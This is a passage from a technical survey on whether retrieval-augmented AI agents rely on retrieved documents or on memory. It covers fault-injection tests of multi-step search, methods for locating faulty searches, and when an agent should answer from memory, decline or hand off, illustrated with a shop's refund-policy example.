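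Yu and colleagues added noise to groups of layers where CRM's signal was strong. In Qwen2.5 14B, noise in layers 4 to 8 reduced CRM's AUC by about 0.4. In Llama and Mistral, noise in the chosen layers reduced it by less than 0.05, while noise in the earliest layers reduced it by between 0.28 and 0.41. The experiment measured the noise's effect on the detector, not on the model's answers, so it shows which layers the detector depends on but not what the model relied on.

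A more direct test would record a detector's output for the original answer, then edit the document and see whether the model's answer changes to match. The closest published test of a probe seems to be by Brink and colleagues, who applied their probe to prompts containing false statements that contradicted the model's memory. Without further training, it outperformed an earlier probe that other researchers had built for such conflicts. But when the prompt and the model's memory conflict, the answer itself usually shows which one the model used. Yu and colleagues write that turning CRM into a test of an answer's source still requires several steps, including experiments that force a model to read or to recall.

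### Access to weights, and use with agents

A company that uses a commercial model through an API normally cannot see the model's hidden states, so it cannot apply these methods directly. It could instead feed the answer to an open model and read that model's hidden states. Yeh and colleagues found that this often works for detecting unsupported statements, including in answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *InterpDetect* (2025) reports that signals from a model with 0.6 billion parameters transfer to larger ones.

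As in leave-one-out tests, though, a stand-in model is a poor guide to reliance because it has memorised different things from the original model. The success of stand-ins also suggests that these scores partly measure support, meaning how well an answer matches the documents.

A company that runs an open model itself has better access to the model's internal activity, but there is little evidence about models of the size it may want to use. Qi and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues none above 13 billion, and Yu and colleagues none above 32 billion. Larger models have memorised more, so their knowledge will overlap with the retrieved documents more often, and results from smaller models may not carry over.

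Detection is harder in agents, which may read dozens of documents and write several queries before answering. CRM's main test used 128-token passages and a single request. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) shows that probes on agents' hidden states can predict when an agent is about to retrieve something from its stored record. The probes had an AUC of 0.765, compared with 0.549 for predictions based on details such as the record's length. However, this result concerns notes saved during a task, not knowledge from training, and the paper does not claim that the probes identify the cause of the agent's decision.

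A company with an open model could adapt the procedure of Brink and colleagues to its private policies. It would find rules that the model can state closed-book and delete them from copies of the policies. It would also include rules that the model does not know, and leave those in the text. The probe's training examples would then at least cover refund periods and fee limits. The company would still have to edit some documents in which the model's memory and the policy agree, to check whether the probe classifies those answers correctly.

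## Tracing an error through an agent's sequence of searches

The tests of reliance on a single answer keep the agent's final input fixed, including everything it retrieved. But an agent that searches repeatedly bases its later queries on what it found earlier, so a different first result could have led it to different documents.

Suppose the customer with the opened headphones asks for a refund, and the first search wrongly returns the shop's business-account policy. The agent may mistake him for a business customer and search for "business refund period headphones", which returns more documents about business accounts. Or, after the same wrong result, it may realise that he is a consumer, search again and find the 14-day rule.

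### How an early error spreads

Small changes to a query can substantially change the search results. *RE-Searcher* (2025) reports that replacing a word with a synonym, or adding or deleting a keyword, often produced results with a similarity of less than 0.6 to the original ones, where 1 means identical. Julka expects repeated searching to make a wrong result more dangerous, because each query can reinforce the last.

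An agent can also keep a mistaken conclusion after it retrieves the right document. Pagadala and colleagues inserted a model's own confidently stated wrong answer into the conversation, then supplied passages containing the right one. Nemotron 3 Nano's accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 73.2% when it read the same passages without the earlier answer, but three other models lost two points or less.

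An agent's later queries can draw on its own reasoning as well as on retrieved text. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries used information that came from the model's own reasoning, and the share exceeded 60% late in the search.

### Recovery from new evidence and from memory

An agent can recover from an early retrieval error by finding the needed document in a later search. If it never finds the document, it may still answer correctly from memory, which masks the error. The kettle customer is told "30 days" either way, but the headphones customer is likely to get the right answer only if a later search finds the document.

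Memory and retrieval can also work together. A model might remember that shops often have special rules for opened headphones, search for such a rule, and find it. Its answer would then rely on the document, but it would not have found the document without memory.

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) measures whether agents recover by finding new evidence. It tracks the share of runs that have found sufficient evidence by each turn, regardless of the final answer, so a correct answer from memory does not count as recovery. A measure based only on final answers would count it. Refining a query or following up on a result helped agents most.

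### Injecting a known fault

When an agent fails on its own, it is hard to be sure which search was responsible. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, therefore introduced faults deliberately. Their test, AgenticRAG-FP, works as follows:

1. An agent answers a question that requires several linked facts, and the program saves its queries and results.
2. The program introduces a fault at one chosen search.
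3. The agent continues from that point, writing its own queries and deciding when to answer.
4. If the answer is right, the run counts as a recovery. If it is wrong, several diagnostic methods try to name the search that contained the fault.

The test includes seven types of fault:

| Fault | What changes at the chosen search |
|---|---|
| Empty retrieval | The search returns nothing |
| Irrelevant documents | Off-topic documents replace the results |
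| Query drift | A different query replaces the agent's own |
| False premise | The results gain a confident false claim |
| Stale evidence | The results gain outdated information |
| Altered fact | One fact changes in an otherwise relevant document |
| Early termination | The agent must answer from what it had already found |

In the main experiment, Pothuru and colleagues introduced four faults that they class as structural: empty retrieval, irrelevant documents, false premises and stale evidence. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an embedding retriever and MuSiQue questions that required three facts, and kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly before they introduced a fault.

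A second experiment altered facts in the search results of agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini with BM25 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. If the answer appeared in the results, the program changed it. Otherwise, it changed a name that the agent had reused in a later query or, if there was none, another name or number.

One question asked who was president of the country that set up a truth commission with Satyo Husodo's birthplace. The agent originally found Indonesia, then East Timor, then the president, Francisco Guterres. When the program replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at the second search, the agent answered that the documents did not give the president's name. A person's name is an implausible substitute for a country, so this edit poorly imitates a wrong policy document, which would normally contain a believable figure.

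### How often the agents recovered

The table gives the share of runs that still ended with a right answer, and the number of runs in each group.

| Fault and question set | Fault at search 1 | Fault at search 2 | Fault at search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, MuSiQue | 82% of 240 | 84% of 224 | 82% of 120 |
| Structural, HotpotQA | 96% of 248 | 98% of 128 | Not tested |
| Altered fact, both sets | 71% of 311 | 70% of 168 | 27% of 48 |

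Recovery was lower on FRAMES, a third question set, at 53% to 65%, but each of those groups had at most 52 runs.

The fall to 27% does not prove that agents have more trouble with late errors, because the 48 runs at search 3 all used MuSiQue, while the other two altered-fact groups also included HotpotQA. Structural faults at search 3 caused no similar fall, perhaps because an empty result prompts an agent to search again while an altered fact looks usable. But the two experiments also used different retrievers and partly different models, which could also explain the difference.

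Agents repeated the false fact in just 60 of the 527 final answers (11%), almost always when the program had changed the answer itself. Even at search 3, only 17% of runs ended with the false fact, while 56% failed in some other way, as in the East Timor case, where the agent gave no name.

Of the 301 runs with later queries, only 19 had the false fact in those queries. The fault may still have changed the queries in the other runs, since an agent can search for the wrong thing without repeating the false word.

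### Naming the faulty search

Pothuru and colleagues compared four main ways to locate the fault in runs that ended wrongly:

- The *coverage method* checks how many words of the right answer appear in each search's results, and names the earliest search that falls below a threshold.
- A *language-model judge* reads the whole run and names the earliest search where the agent went wrong.
- *Fixed-step repair* reruns one search on clean documents, keeps all the other results as they were, and makes the model answer again. If the answer is now right, it blames the repaired search.
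- *Regenerating repair* also reruns one search on clean documents, but then lets the agent carry out new later searches before it answers.

The table shows how often each method named the exact search. The number of failed runs is in brackets.

| Method | Structural, search 1 (43) | Structural, search 2 (36) | Structural, search 3 (21) | Altered fact, search 1 (91) | Altered fact, search 2 (51) | Altered fact, search 3 (35) |
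|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language-model judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Fixed-step repair | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| Regenerating repair | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0.92 | 0.14 | Not tested |

The coverage method's score of 0.91 is almost no evidence that it can locate errors. The first search for a three-fact question usually finds an intermediate fact, such as Indonesia, rather than the final answer, so its results fall below the threshold whether or not they are faulty. The method named search 1 in 96 of the 100 structural failures. A rule that always named search 1 would have scored 1.00 on those failures and 0.00 elsewhere.

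Other tests have a similar weakness. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a finding that, on existing tests of failure diagnosis, always naming the last step as the cause of the failure is right 67% to 96% of the time. That rule does little better than chance on failures whose cause a rerun can confirm.

No method scored above 0.48 on structural faults at searches 2 and 3. If a run had three searches, random guessing would be right about a third of the time, so some of these scores are no better than guessing. The judge named search 3 in 33% of failures when the fault was at search 1, 33% when it was at search 2 and 43% when it was at search 3. Much of its 0.43 score at search 3 may therefore come from a tendency to name late searches.

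The judge did better on altered facts. At search 2, fixed-step repair scored 0.59 and the judge 0.49, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 51 cases, both were right in 19, only fixed-step repair was right in 11, only the judge was right in 6, and both were wrong in 15.

### Why the two repairs can blame the wrong search

Each repair has a weakness. In the shop example, suppose the agent first retrieved the business-account policy, which led it to search for business refund periods. Fixed-step repair would replace the first result with the consumer policy but keep the later documents about business accounts. If those documents still misled the model, the repair would wrongly suggest that the first search hadn't caused the error.

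Regenerating repair avoids this by letting the agent write a new second query. But suppose the first search was fine and the error occurred in the second. When the program reruns the first search, the agent also redoes the second, this time with clean documents. It may well answer correctly, and the program would then wrongly attribute the error to the first search.

This could explain why regenerating repair scored 0.92 for faults at search 1 and only 0.14 at search 2. Both repairs also favoured search 1 because they tried the earliest search first and stopped as soon as an answer was correct. In the altered-fact experiment they could try only two searches, so they never reached search 3, and the missing scores there don't show that the methods failed.

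*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses the related problem that an agent may succeed or fail by chance when it repeats a step. It reruns a step under the same conditions and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its validation used artificial cases with known causes, so it is weaker evidence about real search agents.

AgenticRAG-FP has other limits. Some groups are small, and the failures at each search come largely from different questions, so comparing results across a row does not show how difficulty changes with depth. Pothuru and colleagues also did not resume runs without a fault to see how often the agent would have failed anyway.

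All four methods received the correct answer, which a shop would not have for a live question. They were also applied only to runs that ended in a wrong answer. If the agent had answered correctly from memory after a bad search, the run would have counted as a recovery, and none of the methods would have been used to locate the error.

### Doctor-RAG

The coverage method adapts an idea from Doctor-RAG, a system for diagnosing and repairing failed runs, and AgenticRAG-FP's results list the method as Doctor-RAG. But the original system, described in *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses a trained model for diagnosis, so the scores of 0.00 do not apply to it.

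The diagnosis model reads a failed run, decides whether the retrieved evidence was sufficient, and finds the earliest point of failure. The system then keeps the earlier steps and chooses a repair for the type of error:

| Error | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The answer is right but in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer |
| Reasoning | The evidence was sufficient but the model misused it | Reason again from the same documents |
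| Retriever | A good query did not find the evidence | Reword the query and retrieve more documents |
| Search | Bad reasoning led to a bad query | Make a new plan and search again |

If the headphones agent searched for the consumer policy and got the business one, that would be a retriever error, but if it assumed the customer was a business and searched for the business policy, that would be a search error.

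Jiao and colleagues tested three kinds of agent on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Doctor-RAG corrected 12.4% to 22.5% of failed runs on average, compared with 6.9% to 16.6% for starting from scratch. It was also faster in every comparison, usually taking less than half the time, because it reused earlier work.

The diagnosis model agreed with reference labels 81.3% of the time, but a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, had written those labels. The figure therefore measures how closely the small model matches the larger one, not how often either finds the true cause. In 587 cases where the two models disagreed, using the larger model's label raised the share repaired only modestly, from 17.2% to 19.8%.

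The larger model labelled the evidence insufficient in about 85% of the failures that were not due to format. Other agents can fail very differently. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which examined agents on long searches, attributes only 22.8% of failures to evidence the agent never found. In 25.0% of all failures, the retrieved text already contained the right answer word for word. So a company cannot assume that a failed run means a failed search, or the reverse.

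Doctor-RAG is also poorly suited to masked errors. It starts only when someone knows that the answer is wrong, and its format repair could even preserve a masked error. Jiao and colleagues note that a model may infer the right answer from partial evidence or memory but write it in the wrong form. The system then corrects the wording without repairing the search.

### Did another search repair the error, or did memory?

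Pothuru and colleagues describe recovery as the agent repairing its run through later retrieval, but their measure counts every right answer after a fault, whatever its source. They do not report closed-book accuracy, and no condition keeps the agent from finding the needed document again. In the altered-fact runs, they did not save the later results in enough detail to check which documents the agent found.

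The set-up makes it easy for a second search to succeed, because the fault changes only the agent's copy of the results and leaves the collection intact. Each question also has its own collection, made from the passages supplied with it. If a shop's consumer policy were missing or out of date, an agent could not recover the correct policy by searching the shop's documents again.

Memory could also have contributed much to the recovery. The structural experiment kept only questions that the agent had first answered correctly, which favours questions whose answers it already knew. HotpotQA is also familiar material, and one model in the CMASS tests could answer most of it without documents. The 96–98% recovery there is consistent with successful later searches, but also with a model that barely needed to search.

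The published counts show that later searches cannot explain every recovery. Of the 527 runs in the altered-fact experiment, 350 ended with a right answer but only 301 had a later query, so at least 49 right answers came without another search. Some may have come from memory and others from documents the agent already had, and in some runs the altered fact may not have mattered.

An experiment to separate these explanations would put the same questions through four conditions:

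| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Resume the run with its results unchanged | How often the agent fails by chance |
| Introduce the fault and leave later searches unrestricted | Recovery from all causes |
| Introduce the fault and block the gold documents, including every copy of the needed fact, from later searches | Recovery without the needed document |
| Ask the question with no documents | What memory can supply |

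Suppose, hypothetically, that agents recovered in 82% of unrestricted runs and 30% of blocked runs. The 52-point difference would estimate how much recovery depended on finding the document again. When an agent recovered in a blocked run and the model had also answered the question correctly closed-book, the answer probably came from memory. The remaining recoveries would suggest partial evidence or luck.

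*LiveBrowseComp* comes closest to this experiment, although it introduces no fault partway through. It removed all gold and supporting documents from a collection, let six models search what remained, and counted a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. On average, the models answered 26.1% of questions closed-book but only 6.2% when they searched without the needed documents. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

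So a model may know an answer and still fail to give it after a series of bad searches. If the same thing happened in AgenticRAG-FP, closed-book accuracy would greatly overstate how much memory contributes to recovery. It might not, because these questions were much harder and the remaining documents included deliberately misleading ones. When retrieval failed in the one-pass test by Do and colleagues, GPT-5 still answered most of the questions whose answers it knew.

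Some of the loss may also come from runs that end without an answer. When Pagadala and colleagues gave Nemotron a decisive passage at the start, in 19 of 51 runs it still searched until it reached its limit and returned no answer. Anyone running the blocked condition should count such runs separately from wrong answers.

Another approach is to introduce faults into questions that an agent cannot answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* provides 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before its construction, and every model tested scored below 2% on them closed-book. An agent that recovered from a fault on these questions would almost always have to do so by finding new evidence. The questions would become less useful as newer models trained on those facts, whereas a company can keep writing new fictional policies.

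## Falling back on memory or declining to answer

When an agent's searches don't find the document it needs, it can answer from memory, search somewhere else, or decline to answer. Researchers disagree about which of these is good behaviour. Some treat a correct answer after a failed search as a sign of robustness and build systems to produce more such answers. Others regard any answer without a supporting document as ungrounded and want the agent to decline. They disagree largely because they have different kinds of question in mind.

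### The case for memory

Search results can be a less reliable source of public facts than the model's own memory. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) collected ten Google results for each of about 1,000 questions on general knowledge, biomedicine and obscure subjects. Roughly 70% of the retrieved passages did not contain the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82.0% of the trivia questions correctly without the passages and 76.7% with them.

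In 19.2% of all cases, Claude was right either with documents or without them, but not both. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of these conflicts and the answer with documents in 52.6%, so a system that always used the same source would get about half of them wrong.

Astute RAG has the model compare the two sources in three steps:

1. The model writes a short passage about the question from memory, or nothing if it has no reliable information.
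2. A program adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each with its source. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and drops irrelevant ones.
3. The model proposes an answer from each group and picks the most reliable, considering the source, how many passages agree and how thorough they are.

When asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, the model recalled Zachary Levi, and one retrieved passage also named him. Four others named Jason Lee, and the model correctly chose Lee.

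| Model | Accuracy without documents | With documents | With Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Large | 51.1% | 54.7% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 40.2% | 48.3% | 51.3% |

Claude would have scored about 64.6% if it had always chosen correctly between its two answers, so Astute RAG achieved roughly two thirds of the possible gain. In a harsher test where every retrieved passage was unhelpful, ordinary retrieval lowered Claude's score by more than 50 points, while Astute RAG kept it close to Claude's closed-book accuracy.

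*PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer each question twice, once directly and once from a background passage it has written itself. If the two answers agree, the system doesn't search. It skipped about a quarter of searches on six public question sets and scored 35.0% on average, compared with 33.7% for ordinary retrieval.

### Training a model to keep its own answer

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a model to keep a correct memorised answer when the retrieved text is wrong:

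1. The model answers each training question several times without documents and several times with them.
2. A program rewards the right answers.
3. The program shows the model the documents again and calculates how likely it would be to repeat each closed-book answer. Training raises this probability for answers that earned an above-average reward.
4. For closed-book answers that did worse than average, training lowers the probability, but the program first multiplies the penalty by a number β between 0.01 and 1. Documents usually help, so with the full penalty the model could learn to ignore its memory.

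The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. The false documents contained invented facts. "Ordinary training" rewards right answers in the same way but uses only answers given with documents.

| Documents supplied | Closed-book | Before training | Ordinary training | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one fact needed | 31.7% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 80.9% |
| Correct, several linked facts | 27.7% | 65.7% | 77.6% | 75.1% |
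| False, one fact needed | 32.3% | 11.3% | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| False, several linked facts | 25.9% | 13.5% | 26.9% | 43.9% |

The paper's main reported gain of 22.89 points over ordinary training covers only questions that the model could already answer closed-book. This figure is an average over three question sets, and the gain on the single-fact set was 3.5 points.

In the headphones customer's case, by contrast, the document is correct and the model's memory is wrong. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 69.1% on one set of such questions, compared with 72.2% for ordinary training, and 73.1% on another, compared with 72.0%. Knowledgeable-R1's training did little harm here, but it is risky for a shop because the model may be unable to tell a genuine exception from a false document when both contradict its memory.

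### Why a company's own rules are different

A web page about a film's cast can be wrong, and so can a model's memory of the cast. A refund period is different because the shop's current policy determines the right answer. If the model's memory contradicts a policy that applies to the customer, the memory is always wrong, so the near-even split that Wang and colleagues found doesn't apply. Memory can help only when the agent lacks the right policy, and then the agent is guessing that the shop follows the usual convention.

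Comparing sources by agreement could even make the headphones answer worse. Suppose the agent retrieves the 14-day exception along with two help pages that give the general 30-day period. A passage written from memory would be a third source for 30 days. A careful model would see that the exception is more specific, but going by the number of sources would favour 30 days. If the agent skipped the search whenever two answers from memory agreed, it might answer "30 days" twice and never search for the policy.

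The cost of a mistake matters too. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost *c*, and passing the question to staff cost *h*. If the answer is right with probability *p*, answering is better than passing it on when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > −*h*, or *p* > (*c* − *h*) / (1 + *c*)

In an invented example where *h* is 0.2, a trivia question with a penalty of 1 for a mistake is worth answering if *p* is above 40%. If the penalty for a wrong refund decision is 20, *p* has to be above 94%. Answers from memory might be right for 94% of a shop's refund questions if exceptions are rare, and still be nearly always wrong about headphones. The agent needs the probability that its answer is right for this particular customer, but its confidence may reflect only how common the 30-day convention is.

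### Grading the documents and searching again

If the rule exists somewhere, another search may avoid the choice between memory and silence. READ-GATE makes an agent open a document before it answers, but doesn't check whether the document is any use. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, add that check:

1. A small model scores each retrieved document for relevance to the question.
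2. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system splits the documents into short strips, discards the irrelevant strips and answers from the rest.
3. If every document scores below a lower threshold, the system discards them all, rewrites the question as keywords and searches the web.
4. In all other cases, it combines the filtered documents with web results.

In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with free components and the original grader. The rebuilt system's accuracy on 1,385 PopQA questions about obscure subjects was 54.4%, compared with 51.4% for plain retrieval and 54.9% for the original system. This was a single run. The plain system also read only the top-ranked document, so part of the three-point gain may come from reading more text.

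That run did not include a second search. For 252 questions the grader rejected every document, so the model had to answer from memory, and it still got 36.1% of them right. A system meant to correct retrieval errors can therefore hide them if nobody records the rejections. Adding Wikipedia search raised accuracy on the uncertain cases from 19.3% to 23.0%, but the overall score reported for that version was lower, at 53.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the gain.

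Yalavarthi also examined nine of the grader's decisions and found that the grader mostly matched names. It gave a low score to a correct document about who directed *Titanic*, apparently because its training data included few film titles. Such a grader might well approve the business-account policy for the kettle question, since the policy and the question both mention returns and the same shop. On questions about people's religion, Yalavarthi's grader usually approved at least one document, yet only 5% of the answers were right.

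The web search in steps 3 and 4 is also risky for a shop, because it would probably return other shops' policies. The agent would then get the same 30-day convention from documents instead of memory, and could now cite a source for it. For private rules, the second search has to be limited to the company's own collection.

### Declining when the evidence is weak

Strict instructions can make a model decline whenever its documents are off-topic, as one did in all 147 runs of an earlier experiment. Retrieval on its own tends to make models decline less often. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

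The simplest remedy is to stop whenever the retrieved text is insufficient for a definite answer. But on MuSiQue this would have cost GPT-4o nearly half its right answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combine sufficiency with confidence:

1. A rating model labels the retrieved text as sufficient (*s* = 1) or insufficient (*s* = 0).
2. The answering model estimates the probability *k* that its answer is correct.
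3. A formula fitted to earlier answers estimates the chance of an error:

   P(error) = σ(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*k* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*s*)

Here σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the constants *b* come from the fitting. The system declines to answer if the risk is above a limit the company sets.

A lower limit makes the answers more accurate but reduces *coverage*, the share of questions that the system answers. Joren and colleagues report that, for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, their method increased the share of answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone at the same coverage. The largest gains were for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right 18.4% of the time, the fitted formula gave sufficiency no weight and there was no gain.

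The kettle answer could get through this filter, because high confidence can offset an insufficient document. If most of the earlier answers used for fitting were ordinary cases, the formula would rate confident answers as likely to be right even without a document. A shop could avoid this by requiring sufficient text for every policy question, whatever the model's confidence, though an outdated policy would still pass.

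Training the model itself to decline has been less reliable. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. Separate checks could also be improved, and Filice and colleagues show that systems which use one to trigger a fallback perform better overall when the check is more accurate.

### Labelling claims that come from memory

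In *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) let the model use its memory but require it to label what it draws from memory. Each statement needs a reference, either an exact quotation from a document or a passage the model recites from memory with a confidence score. In one example, the model quotes a document to show that the Treaty on European Union was signed in the Netherlands, then recites from memory that the country's capital is Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8.

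To create training examples, the experimenters had the model write several passages about a question from memory. The share containing the right answer became the confidence score. GPT-4o then wrote complete answers with references, and a program rejected any that were wrong or had unsupported citations. The experimenters trained the model on the rest, giving extra weight to the references, citation marks and confidence scores.

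The most relevant results are for questions that the model could answer from memory but its five documents could not. Llama 3.1 8B got 62.2% of these right after training, compared with 49.3% when prompted to use the same format. For the 70B model, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 75.6%. Shen and colleagues measured the quality of the confidence scores by sorting the recited passages into groups *B* with similar scores:

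calibration error = Σ<sub>*B*</sub> (|*B*| / *N*) × |share of *B* that is accurate − average confidence in *B*|

*N* is the number of recited passages. The error was 0.11 for the smaller model and 0.09 for the larger one, so stated confidence was off by about 10 percentage points on average.

In this group, 89.8% of the larger model's statements that cited memory followed from the recited passage, compared with 62.0% of statements that cited documents. The figure for memory may be inflated because a model can write a passage to fit its claim. The trained models also mislabelled some answers as their own knowledge, at rates of 5.4% (8B) and 10.5% (70B) on questions where only the documents had the answer.

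The opposite mistake, in which the model recalls an answer but cites a document for it, matters more for masked errors. The 8B model tended to cite documents both when it had memorised nothing about a question and when it had memorised a lot. An agent that has memorised the 30-day convention well may therefore cite the policy whenever it can, even when the figure came from memory.

The confidence score wouldn't protect the headphones customer either. It reflects how consistently the model recalls an answer, and the model might recall "30 days" as consistently for headphones as for kettles.

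### What the methods cost

| Method | Extra time or computing | Effect on coverage | Right answers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astute RAG | Under 5% more tokens than ordinary retrieval | Little, since it aims to answer | It picks the wrong side in about 20% of conflicts |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | Training, which needs access to the model's weights | Little | Up to about 4.3 points with correct documents (Llama 3.1 8B), compared with ordinary training |
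| Corrective retrieval | One run of a small model per document, plus any new search | Little | Those in documents that the grader wrongly rejects |
| Sufficiency and confidence | A rating of the text, plus 20 sampled answers and repeated checks in the open-model version | Falls as the limit tightens | Those above the risk limit |
| Labelling memory | Training and longer replies | Declines only if both sources fail | None overall in the tests, where accuracy rose |

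Astute RAG also needs a capable model. When *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* tested it with false documents, Astute RAG did slightly worse than ordinary prompting on Qwen2.5 7B and clearly worse on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Designing a test that memory cannot pass

Before choosing a method, a company needs to know how its agent behaves when retrieval fails. Five measures would make a test more informative:

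1. Score retrieval and the answer together, question by question. Count right answers without the needed document separately, as possible masked errors.
2. Ask every question closed-book. If the model gets one right, a right answer to it later is weak evidence that the search works.
3. Replace the rules in a copy of the collection with plausible figures that the model did not give closed-book.
4. Pair each ordinary case with its exception, and give credit only when the agent gets both right.
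5. Run the test again after every policy change, with new reference answers. Keep the old answers on file to see how often the agent still gives them.

The table applies this to the shop. In every version, the agent must state both the decision and the refund period, because "no" alone can be right by luck.

| Version | Days since purchase | Right answer for the kettle | Right answer for opened headphones | Result for an agent that always answers "30 days" |
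|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 20 | Yes, 30 days | No, 14 days | Right on the kettle only |
| Altered policy | 20 | No, 17 days | No, 7 days | Wrong on both |
| Policy removed | 20 | No rule found | No rule found | Wrong on both |
| General period cut to 21 days | 25 | No, 21 days | No, 14 days | Wrong on both |

An agent that always answers "30 days" gets half the questions right in the first version but fails the pair. The last version uses a kettle bought 25 days ago because one bought 20 days ago would qualify under both the old rule and the new one.

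If the agent still says "30 days" after the change, the staff should check what it retrieved before concluding that it answered from memory, since the collection may still contain an old copy of the policy. They should also record coverage, the share of questions the agent answers, because an agent that declines every question would pass the version with no policy and never give a wrong answer.

Exceptions make up half of a paired test, so the overall score will be lower than the agent's accuracy with real customers. The shop should report the two halves separately and use enough pairs to estimate accuracy precisely. With 100 pairs, an agent that got half the exceptions right would have a true accuracy on exceptions of roughly 40% to 60%, a much narrower range than ten exceptions would give.

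### Choosing by type of question

Most of the results above come from public questions, so the following rule is a judgement about how to apply them. No study has tested the rule as a whole.

Falling back on memory is acceptable for stable public facts, such as whether vinegar removes limescale from a kettle, when a mistake would do little harm. Declining to answer such questions would annoy customers without protecting anyone.

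A customer may ask about something the shop doesn't control, such as how long a manufacturer's guarantee usually lasts, and act on the answer. The agent can then answer from memory, but it should say that it found no document and tell the customer where to check.

The agent should not answer from memory when the question concerns the company's own rules, a customer's eligibility, or an action that moves money or changes an account. It can search the company's collection again, and then it should pass the question to staff. Telling the customer that an answer came from memory is not enough, since Air Canada had to pay even though its chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy.

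Under this rule, the kettle customer would have to wait for staff to give her an answer that the model could have guessed. Most customers with ordinary requests would face the same delay whenever the search failed, which is a real drawback. But the shop would also learn from each handover that a search had failed, before anyone asked about headphones.
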